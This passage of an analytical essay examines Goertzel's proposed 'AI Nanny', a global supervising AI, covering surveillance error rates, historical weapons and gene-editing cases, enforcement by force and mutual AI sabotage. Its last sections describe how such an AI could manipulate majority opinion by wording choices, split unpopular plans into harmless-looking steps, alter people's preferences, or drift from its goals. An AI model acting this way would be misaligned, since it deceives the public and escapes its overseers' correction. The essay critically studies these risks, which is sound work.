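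He calculates that if the cost fell to about 140 US dollars per person a year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global economic output. That is 38 cents a day for each person, or about 1.1 trillion dollars a year for eight billion people. The 140-dollar figure is an assumption rather than a forecast, and it depends on the software rarely alerting the officers. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once in ten years, the officers would have more than two million false alarms to review every day.

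Asked whether worldwide surveillance was too hard to build, Goertzel answered that the technology was advancing very fast for reasons unrelated to a Nanny. Bostrom's figures make that answer more credible, but they also count against Goertzel's premise that humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of the technology available in 2019 could already contain a considerable share of Type 1 threats. If so, ordinary governments with narrow AI tools might do much of the detection that Goertzel assigns to the Nanny.

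Brain enhancement fits the hypothesis badly. Bostrom wants policing that can stop acts condemned by a very large supermajority, which he sets at more than 99 per cent of people in his definition of the default condition. Almost everybody condemns blowing up a city, but in a Chinese survey cited by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) in *Making sense of it all*, nearly 70 per cent of people opposed gene editing for non-medical purposes such as raising IQ. That majority still leaves tens of millions of families who might not report a neighbour.

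Bostrom names AI and nanotechnology (specifically atomically precise manufacturing) as possible sources of Type 2a danger, in which the threat comes from states. Domestic surveillance does not restrain the state that runs it, and he warns that it could make conflict between states worse. Goertzel's Nanny would have an advantage over domestic surveillance because it would watch governments as well as citizens.

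The blog post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. The first point matters if destruction takes many people, but much less if one person can cause it. It also has little bearing on the projects that would most concern a supervising AI, since someone building a more intelligent mind or a molecular factory would probably mean well.

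Bostrom also argues that a monitoring system would have to exist before anyone knew it was necessary. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, leaving only hours or days to respond. He suggests building the system early and keeping it largely switched off, but admits that this would give any later tyrant a ready-made tool.

### Ten thousand false alarms

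Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has 10 million research and engineering projects and that 100 of them are dangerous. A detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. The result is

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms,

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of all projects correctly, but fewer than one in a hundred of the projects it flags is dangerous. Dangerous projects are so rare that even a tiny error rate among harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half of the flagged projects to be dangerous, the detector would have to flag only about 0.001 per cent of harmless projects, a hundred times fewer than it does now.

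Ten thousand false alarms a year is about 27 a day. A worldwide supervisor could easily manage that if each alarm led only to a closer look, but a raid for each one would be a serious injustice. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This example has almost exactly that ratio, but the supervisor would be trying to act before any city was lost, when people would have much less reason to accept such a ratio.

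A second check that cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 99 per cent of the true ones would leave about 100 false alarms and 98 true ones. It could do this only if it used different evidence from the first check. For example, a laboratory that legitimately grows dangerous viruses to make vaccines would look suspicious from its purchases, and an inspector who found the viruses in its freezer would have no less reason to suspect it.

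### Dual-use research

The vaccine laboratory is an example of dual-use research, which can serve both harmless and dangerous ends, so its content alone does not show its purpose. In a test described in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, changed their drug-design AI model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The staff and computers were the same as before, so a monitor that tracked purchases, hiring and power use would not have detected the change.

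The technologies in Goertzel's proposal overlap with ordinary research. A microscope that places carbon atoms could lead to better electronics or to a molecular arm. Mapping a brain helps people study dementia, and it also helps them emulate a brain. The people involved may not yet have decided which use they want. If so, even perfect knowledge of their intentions would not show whether the project is dangerous.

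A rule based on capabilities instead of purposes, like the one for molecular factories, works less well for general scientific knowledge. Better methods for predicting how molecules behave would help people make medicines, poisons and molecular factories, and a supervisor that waited for a distinctly dangerous use might have very little time left to act.

### Two hundred years without a miss

The detector in the example misses only one dangerous project in a hundred, but one could be enough. Call a project decisive if it would end the supervisor's control or cause a catastrophe, and let p be the chance of missing one in any given year. If p stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of missing none in 200 years is

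(1 − p)²⁰⁰.

The supervisor's chance of getting through the whole term is about 13 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and about 82 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance, p would have to be about 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. If people then relaunched the Nanny for another two centuries, as Goertzel was prepared to consider, the 82 per cent would fall to about 67 per cent.

These are demanding standards. If 100 projects began every year that would be decisive unless the supervisor noticed them, keeping p at 0.1 per cent would mean catching 99.999 per cent of them. The supervisor could miss fewer projects by flagging them on weaker evidence, but it would then raise more false alarms. It would also learn from experience, so p might fall over the decades. However, Goertzel expects dangerous work to need less money and skill as technology advances, which would tend to raise p.

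The supervisor would have more chances to notice a longer project. If it had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a particular project each year, even after missing it in earlier years, a ten-year project would have only about one chance in a thousand of staying hidden throughout. The real chance could be higher, because whatever hides a project in its first year may also hide it in later years.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

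The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for about 15 years. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. In April 1974, before the treaty had come into force, it created Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to do civilian work. Biopreparat eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people at research institutes, instrument makers and production plants. One centre at Obolensk, near Moscow, had at least 40 fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall.

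Western governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Another senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed his account after defecting to the United States in 1992.

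Even a very large project can be hard to recognise if its buildings have an innocent use. Fermentation tanks also make vaccines and antibiotics, so satellite pictures could not show what the tanks were for. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the government that should have reported violations was committing them. A Nanny with sensors inside every building would have done much better than Western spies outside, but it would have needed to place those sensors in secret military laboratories against the wishes of a nuclear power.

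### He Jiankui's edited babies

The first gene-edited babies came from a much smaller project. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used CRISPR on embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Chen and colleagues relate that, according to the official Chinese investigation, he began assembling a secret team in June 2016 and recruited eight couples from March 2017 using forged ethics papers. The man in each couple had HIV, which barred him from fertility treatment in China, so He's team had healthy people take the blood tests instead.

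Other records were also misleading. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* adds that the hospital named in the ethics approval denied reviewing the study, and that many of the fertility technicians and obstetricians probably did not know what the study was. A monitor that relied on clinic files would have seen ordinary fertility treatment for healthy couples.

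The gene-edited twin girls were born in October 2018. He Jiankui's team entered the trial in a public Chinese registry on 8 November, and a journalist who had found the entry broke the story on 25 November. The registry exposed the project, but only after the births and only because the team had chosen to register it.

Cohen (2019), in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’*, reports that a public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui later listed about 60 outsiders who had known or suspected what he was doing. In Kofler's *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (2019), some scientists who had spoken to him say they kept quiet because they were unsure of his intentions. Chen and colleagues add that other likely reasons were the risk of harming a scientist's reputation or breaking a confidence, and the lack of an obvious body to report a foreign experiment to. They believe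 that earlier disclosure might have prevented the pregnancy.

On this point the case favours a supervising AI, which would have read the messages and would not have worried about its career. Sixty people knew the secret, so a monitor with access to their email would have had many chances to find it. A future team that knew about such a monitor would presumably tell fewer people and write less down.

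The affair also shows how hard it can be to establish the facts afterwards. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that more than a year later, American researchers and universities had given only incomplete accounts, and Chinese censors were blocking a news story that asked what had happened to the twins.

In both cases, the decisive information came from people inside the project, through Pasechnik's defection and He's registry entry. Two cases are too few to establish how often detection fails. They may also be unrepresentative, because both secrets eventually came out and nobody can count the projects that stayed hidden.

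### The room full of chimps

Goertzel's answer is that the Nanny would be intelligent enough to watch people as a person watches a room full of chimps. The comparison is partly convincing for known routes. A Nanny could study all 10 million projects in detail and connect a helium purchase in one country with a chemist's new job in another, and it would know which steps a molecular factory requires. It would probably raise far fewer false alarms than human inspectors, and it might have recognised Obolensk from a few equipment orders.

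But the Nanny's intelligence cannot make up for evidence that its sensors never collected. In Goertzel's comparison, the person watching the chimps can see the whole room. He Jiankui could deceive doctors without being cleverer than them because he controlled which blood samples they saw. People also know when somebody is watching them, can study the watcher's methods and can forge documents, all of which chimps would find difficult. They could use AI tools too, so the Nanny should be compared with people using the best software they can hide from it.

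The greatest difficulty is recognising a dangerous route that nobody has foreseen. A person watching chimps already understands any tool a chimp is likely to invent, but the Nanny would be looking for inventions that neither people nor the Nanny had yet made. Bostrom recalls that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A report of the remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction while out walking. A monitor with Rutherford's knowledge would have had no reason to watch the German chemists who split uranium atoms in 1938, and those chemists were not trying to make a weapon.

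Experts can also misjudge a device they designed themselves. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. A Nanny would make fewer such mistakes, but it would be supervising more advanced research, near the limits of what it understood.

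The Nanny could protect itself against unknown routes by permitting only research that it fully understood. Every new line of work would then be forbidden until the Nanny could predict where it led. Research is worth doing largely because nobody can predict this, so the rule would stop a great deal of science. It would come close to the general relinquishment that Goertzel thought people could never enforce and that Bostrom considers an existential catastrophe in its own right.

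## Stopping a project by force

A supervising AI could stop a project that a company or government wants to finish only if it were stronger than they are, and somebody would first have to give it that power. Goertzel concedes that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate or one party would have to install the machine "without asking everybody else's permission". He finds both routes conceivable and expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see the risks. He does not say what would happen to nuclear weapons in either case, although several governments could use theirs to resist the machine or to keep anyone from finishing it.

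### Two ways to install it

The cooperative route has a precedent in the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Governments building a Nanny together would also have to agree on who gives up what first, because each would have to abandon its own AI projects before the machine could protect it from a partner that cheated. Each would therefore have a reason to keep a secret project in reserve, and if several did, the race would continue in secret.

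Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, object that Goertzel leaves the main problem unsolved: how the first AI would gain worldwide power. An AI created in the United States would have to prevent the creation of another in China, and international law could treat that as an act of war. A government that expected this might launch a nuclear attack before the AI was finished. A country might get around the problem by gaining an overwhelming military advantage through some means other than AI, such as nanotechnological weapons. But it would then be using a technology that the supervising AI would forbid to everyone else.

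### Why rivals might not wait

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a milder case, in which the United States develops very powerful AI and wants its adversaries to believe that it will not use the AI to destroy them. Such a promise is hard to believe because the gains from breaking it could be larger than any penalty that looks serious today. Also, by the time the United States could break the promise, it might have new leaders, or the same leaders might want different things.

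Patell and Guest still see some hope, because real governments would be unsure whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would abuse it. A Nanny project would remove much of that uncertainty, since its builders would be openly trying to make a machine that could overrule every government. They couldn't reassure anyone by leaving out that ability, because the machine would need it to enforce the ban.

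A rival that took the project seriously could race to finish its own machine, attack first, or hide its work so that nobody attacked it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why fear of disaster might not hold anyone back. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I a fixed cost. Striking first is better than waiting only if

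V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If π is 0.9 and I is 10, for example, V must exceed about 122 when D is 1,000 and about 1,122 when D is 10,000. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's version of the AGI race, D does not affect the decision, because the paper assumes that the loser cannot retaliate and that a country that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. This result depends heavily on the second assumption. If waiting gave the two sides time to reach an agreement, the size of the disaster would matter again.

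Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government racing because it expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power should expect its rivals to fear that power enough to fight.

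The more convincing a plan to build a Nanny is, the more reason other governments have to stop it. The danger would peak just before completion, when the builders would be least willing to give up.

### From a warning to an air strike

Once installed, the supervisor could choose among responses of increasing severity. The table lists what each one needs and how it might fail.

| Response | What it needs | Individual | Company | State | Nuclear-armed state |
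|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A known person in charge | May not care | May fear losing to competitors | May deny that the project exists | May answer with a threat |
| Denial of inputs | A scarce input | May need only common tools | May have stockpiles or other suppliers | May develop its own supply | Probably has its own industry |
| Seizure | Physical access | May have hidden copies | May have branches abroad | Can refuse entry | Can refuse entry and threaten war |
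| Sabotage | Secret access to equipment | Can replace it cheaply | Can rebuild | Can rebuild and hide better | May retaliate |
| Arrest | Police or robots on the spot | May have taught others | Can replace its staff | Protects its scientists | Protects its scientists |
| Armed attack | Superior weapons | May have innocent neighbours | May employ people who know nothing of the danger | May fight back and start again in secret | May start a nuclear war |

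Goertzel's Nanny would rarely need the measures in the last rows against individuals and companies, because it could lock a laboratory or cut off its power within minutes. Governments would find this much harder. They can arrest a researcher, but that may stop a project without keeping the researcher out of the field for good. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for his work on gene-edited babies, which ended his gene-editing trial. After his release in 2022, he announced plans for new research on gene editing.

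Cutting off a large state's supplies is also only a partial solution. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by buying smuggled chips and developing their own. Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 chip factories worldwide and thought that closing them might slow AI drastically, but warned that enough computers might already exist to create a dangerous system.

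Some kinds of brain enhancement would produce a person. The supervisor could confiscate a gene-editing laboratory's equipment, but once an enhanced child was born, it could only watch or restrain somebody who had done nothing wrong. Deleting an emulation might amount to killing someone. The supervisor would therefore have to act against these projects much earlier, while there was only equipment to seize, and would have weaker evidence for doing so.

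### An agency that would amount to a world government

Turchin and colleagues distinguish between local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sort the global ones into four groups:

1. No AI: a ban, a shortage of some input or outright destruction prevents anyone from building AGI.
2. One AI: the first powerful AI prevents the creation of any others.
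3. Many AIs: a network of AIs acts as a police force and stops any single one from taking over.
4. Humans inside AI: enhanced or emulated people become part of the AI or control it.

The Nanny belongs to the second group. The fourth would use technologies that a Nanny might prohibit.

The first group would not require anyone to build a ruling machine, but Turchin and colleagues conclude that an agency able to enforce an AI ban would be functionally equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI. They consider a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This agency would need much tighter and faster controls than the IAEA has, and the power to use force, possibly including cyber weapons or even nuclear weapons. They think governments are unlikely to create such an agency based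 on theory alone, though a spectacular AI accident might change their minds.

This argument is persuasive for a ban that has to work against every state, including the strongest. It is less persuasive for a ban that the strongest states want and enforce mainly against others, which is closer to how nuclear controls have worked. Such a ban requires an alliance of powerful governments rather than a world government, but nobody could restrain those governments if they changed their minds.

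Turchin and colleagues also describe weaker versions of the Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network that has little intelligence of its own and would enforce a ban on self-improving systems. This network might be easier to control than Goertzel's Nanny, but its users would need just as much force to act on what it found.

### What inspectors and sanctions achieved

The IAEA's experience in three countries shows how much inspectors depend on a government's cooperation or defeat. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered the programme and dismantled it.

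Enforcement failed in North Korea even though detection had worked. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that the country had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite years of United Nations sanctions.

Sanctions did more in Iran, where they helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond its limits. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The attack destroyed equipment, but the outside world also lost much of its knowledge of the programme, because Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors could no longer verify where more than 400 kilograms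 of highly enriched uranium was.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the United Nations Security Council condemned it unanimously.

People still disagree about what the raid achieved. Its defenders say the reactor could have produced plutonium for a bomb, and that without the raid Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a serious weapons programme in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the effort grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the attack. He is a questionable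 witness because some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved wrong.

Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. She argues that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also gave it a stronger motive to seek a bomb and triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. The programme ended only after Iraq lost a war and was subjected to intrusive inspections, neither of which Israel could have counted on in 1981.

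Stuxnet, a computer program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges that enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. Analysts estimate that it put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that this was probably only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced the machines and had about 19,000 installed by 2013.

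Stuxnet did less damage to its target than the bombing of Osirak, but it caused no known deaths and did not start a war. It may have gained some time for the negotiations that followed. This would be a fairly good result for a supervisor that only had to delay a project for a year or two, but Goertzel's Nanny would have to keep dangerous projects from succeeding for 200 years.

### Threatening to sabotage each other

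In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way for states to restrain each other without a supervisor. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

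Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, divide the argument into four steps. First, superintelligence would bring world domination. Second, China would rather risk war than be dominated by the United States. Third, the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. Fourth, the two countries would therefore settle into a peace in which neither races ahead. Wildeford and Delaney doubt the first step, because a rival could steal the leading system or keep enough nuclear weapons safe to deter the system's owner.

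They also list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly lacks four of them. A missile launch is an unmistakable signal, but AI improves gradually. A rival may not see the improvement, may not know who is behind an AI attack, and may not share the other side's understanding of the rules. It is uncertain whether AI meets the other three conditions: the means of retaliation survive a first strike, retaliation succeeds, and the weapons stay under their owner's control. The target can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

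Hendrycks has suggested that states could agree on a clear line not to cross, which is having thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. He expects such an effort to take months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI replies that the effort might move too fast for anyone to react, and that waiting for it leaves almost no margin for error. States could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but this is circular, because they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. This criticism looks stronger in 2026, when AI systems already do part of AI research and the remaining steps could be small.

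Analysts disagree about how well states could see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the scheme assumes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely, since American security is probably too weak to prevent it, but adds that many influential people in China doubt that current methods can lead to superintelligence. China might therefore have accurate information and still see no reason to act.

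Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that it is better to turn this impulse into a stable system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, and that the threat alone could lead countries to avoid provocative projects. These are reasonable arguments for agreeing on limits and keeping channels of communication open, but they do not show that sabotage would work if the threat failed. MIRI's essay mentions exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. Sabotage often slowed both sides down, but the essay's author had yet to see it halt AI development.

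MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2023, when he wrote that the parties to an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Others want to avoid such threats and prefer to make countries more resilient, including Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

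Mutual sabotage also conflicts with the plan for a Nanny. A country that built a Nanny alone would be making the kind of bid for dominance that other states would sabotage. Even a joint project would be safe only if every state able to sabotage it had joined or agreed to leave it alone. If mutual sabotage worked, it would hold back AI but do little about less visible projects in embryo clinics or microscopy laboratories.

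### What survives an attack

After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq still had its physicists. Attacking a building also can't stop knowledge from spreading. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked at Natanz were based on those designs, which were still available when Iran needed replacements.

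AI is even easier to preserve, because a trained model is a set of computer files. A company can keep copies on several continents and restart work from the latest one. Wildeford and Delaney add that the company can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. A published method for editing embryos that many people know how to use would also survive the loss of any single clinic.

Some knowledge is more fragile. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building nuclear weapons depends partly on skills that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. In the 2000s, American engineers took years to make Fogbank, a secret material used in older warheads, because few of the experienced staff remained and the records were incomplete. Placing single atoms with a microscope probably depends on similar skills, so breaking up an experienced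 team could delay molecular nanotechnology more than destroying the team's instruments would. To make the delay last, though, the supervisor would have to keep those scientists from working together or training successors, possibly for the rest of their lives.

If each attack delayed a determined state by three years, the supervisor would have to attack about 67 times in 200 years to hold back that one state. The state would also learn from every attack what to hide or bury. The alternative is to stay after the first attack and keep inspectors or robots in the country permanently. The victors of the Gulf War were able to insist on inspectors in Iraq for several years. In a nuclear-armed state, the supervisor would first have to neutralise the arsenal. Rendall and colleagues report a disagreement over whether any AI could do this. Some analysts worry that AI could locate hidden submarines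 and missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

### Attacking the wrong project

In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the US government accused of helping to make chemical weapons. The evidence included a soil sample that officials said contained an ingredient of nerve gas, but outside experts questioned it. The factory was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicines, and nobody has shown that it made anything else. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a far more harmful mistake. Its supporters said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors on the ground had found none, and the search after the invasion found no stockpiles. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed.

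Even a good detector would flag many harmless projects, so the supervisor would need to decide how sure it must be before attacking. Let q be the chance that a suspected project is dangerous, s the chance that an attack would stop it, L the number of people the project would otherwise kill, and C the expected number of deaths from the attack. On average, attacking saves lives only if

q × s × L > C.

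Suppose that the project could kill all eight billion people and that an attack would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. Suppose also that attacking a nuclear-armed state carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills a billion people. C, the expected number of deaths from attacking, is then 10 million, and the attack is worthwhile if q, the probability that the suspicion is correct, is above 0.25 per cent. The supervisor would therefore attack even if about 399 in 400 such suspicions were wrong.

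A machine that followed this rule would, on average, attack 400 projects at the threshold for every one that was dangerous. If each attack had a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance that 400 attacks would start one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the possible loss is enormous, because even a very weak suspicion then seems to justify force. The supervisor could reduce the danger by inspecting a project before attacking it, which would usually show whether the suspicion was right. But nuclear-armed states are the most able to refuse an inspection, and a refusal does not prove guilt, since a government may only want to protect its military secrets.

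## Whether the supervisor would keep to its mandate

A supervising AI strong enough to overrule a nuclear-armed state would be too strong for anyone to stop if it misread its orders. Goertzel's plan therefore needs a machine that would do what its makers intended throughout its 200-year term, and they would have to get it right before installing it. He thinks people could build one because a Nanny leaves out the hardest part of Friendly AI, in which the machine repeatedly redesigns itself. His critics reply that most of the other difficulties remain and that guarding the world adds new ones.

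### How much easier a Nanny would be

Someone once told Goertzel that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its friendly goals, which he found "wholly implausible". A machine that rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent must keep its goals through every rewrite, and its makers would face a huge and probably irreducible uncertainty about the result. A Nanny avoids both problems, so he considered it "merely" a very difficult, very large project in science and engineering. In 2011 he thought a serious effort might finish one in a couple of decades.

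Goertzel divided the work into building a slightly superhuman AGI and then "nannifying" it. He expected the second step to be little trouble for systems such as OpenCog, in which programmers write out the goals explicitly, but harder if the AGI closely imitated a brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. He bet that systems with explicit goals would arrive first, and so far he has been wrong. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and their developers understand only parts of how they work. By Goertzel's reasoning, such systems would be hard to turn into a Nanny.

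Muehlhauser and Salamon object that a safe Nanny requires solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. This objection is easier to judge with the problems side by side.

| Problem | Friendly superintelligence | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying what people want | Needed | Needed |
| Getting the machine to pursue it | Needed | Needed |
| Keeping the goals intact as the machine learns | Needed | Needed for 200 years |
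| Keeping the goals intact through repeated redesign | Needed | Not needed if the limit on self-improvement holds |
| Making the limit on self-improvement hold | Not needed | Needed |
| Finding every dangerous project with limited intelligence | Not needed | Needed |
| Handing power to a suitable successor | Not needed | Needed |

Goertzel is right that a working limit would remove one of the hardest problems, perhaps the hardest. But he does not count the problems in the last three rows, which arise only because the Nanny is a temporary guardian of limited intelligence. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong discussion that Althaus started, thought the Nanny looked even harder than Friendly AI, because the usual difficulties apply about equally to both and the Nanny's makers must also get it to carry out one specific wish.

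Another commenter, MinibearRex, argued that anyone who can program goals into a mind above the human level must already be able to state all of human morality, and that settling for a lesser goal would be insanely dangerous. This goes too far, since a guard who only has to stop people building bombs doesn't need a full account of morality. However, a machine that must avoid whatever a strong majority would oppose needs to understand nearly everything people care about. That has become easier since 2011, because language models trained on human writing can often identify what people would find objectionable without a formal definition, but getting a machine to act on that understanding every time is a separate problem.

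The fourth premise may still be true, but it only compares two difficult projects. Goertzel and Pitt thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee the friendliness of an advanced AGI, and the Nanny would be an advanced AGI with control of the world.

### Fixed goals in a changing world

Critics also asked Goertzel why the Nanny would not replace its goals with ones that suited it better, such as becoming a dictator. He answered that it would have no motive to do so. The saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and people are not built to pursue fixed goals rationally. A machine that chooses actions by how well they serve its present goals would normally reject a change to those goals, because it would then serve them less well.

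This is a good answer to the fear that the Nanny would turn greedy, but not to a point jimrandomh made in the same LessWrong discussion: goals can drift without self-modification, because the world changes and so do the definitions the machine uses to understand it. The Nanny must help to abolish disease, for example, but the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A Nanny built in 1950 with the medical definitions of the day might have spent decades trying to cure homosexuality. It might have avoided that mistake if it had been free to update its definitions, but its makers could not have known what else it would come to call a disease.

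Over two centuries, the Nanny would face many such cases. If doctors could restore a person from a brain scan, it would have to decide whether someone whose body had perished was dead. If its approved laboratories created emulations, it would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person counted as a thousand people when estimating what a majority would oppose. An inhibition against changing its goals would preserve their wording but wouldn't settle either question.

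### How to obtain a majority

The rule about majority opposition depends on what people would think if they knew about an action in advance. It doesn't require a vote, so the Nanny would estimate the answer itself and thus decide whether its own actions were allowed. Even an honest vote would depend on the wording. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. A machine that chose the wording could therefore have obtained a majority for either programme.

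The Nanny could also divide an unpopular action into harmless-looking parts, as jimrandomh noted. Most people might oppose a plan to put every fertility clinic under the Nanny's control, but not object to a new licensing rule, a change of supplier, a shared patient database and robots to replace retiring staff, which together would have much the same effect. The rule could apply to whole plans instead, but then the Nanny would have to disclose its plans honestly, and somebody would have to define where one plan stops and another begins. Some actions would be too complex for people to understand and therefore to oppose. After a few good decades, people might also trust the Nanny so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

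A machine could take advantage of this without being malicious. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of an AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and alters their brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. The Nanny would have less reason to do that, because majority opinion only limits what it may do and is not something it tries to maximise. But if most people wanted a cure that required nanotechnology, the Nanny's mandate to block nanotechnology would conflict with that limit. Persuading people to stop wanting the cure would remove the conflict without breaking either rule.

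### Accepting the right corrections

To guard against imprecise goals, Goertzel would instruct the Nanny to be open-minded about suggested corrections. He grants that it might misread this instruction too, so he wants its makers to get a feel for how it behaves before they give it too much power. He answers only "Oops" when asked what would happen if somebody found a fatal flaw shortly after launch.

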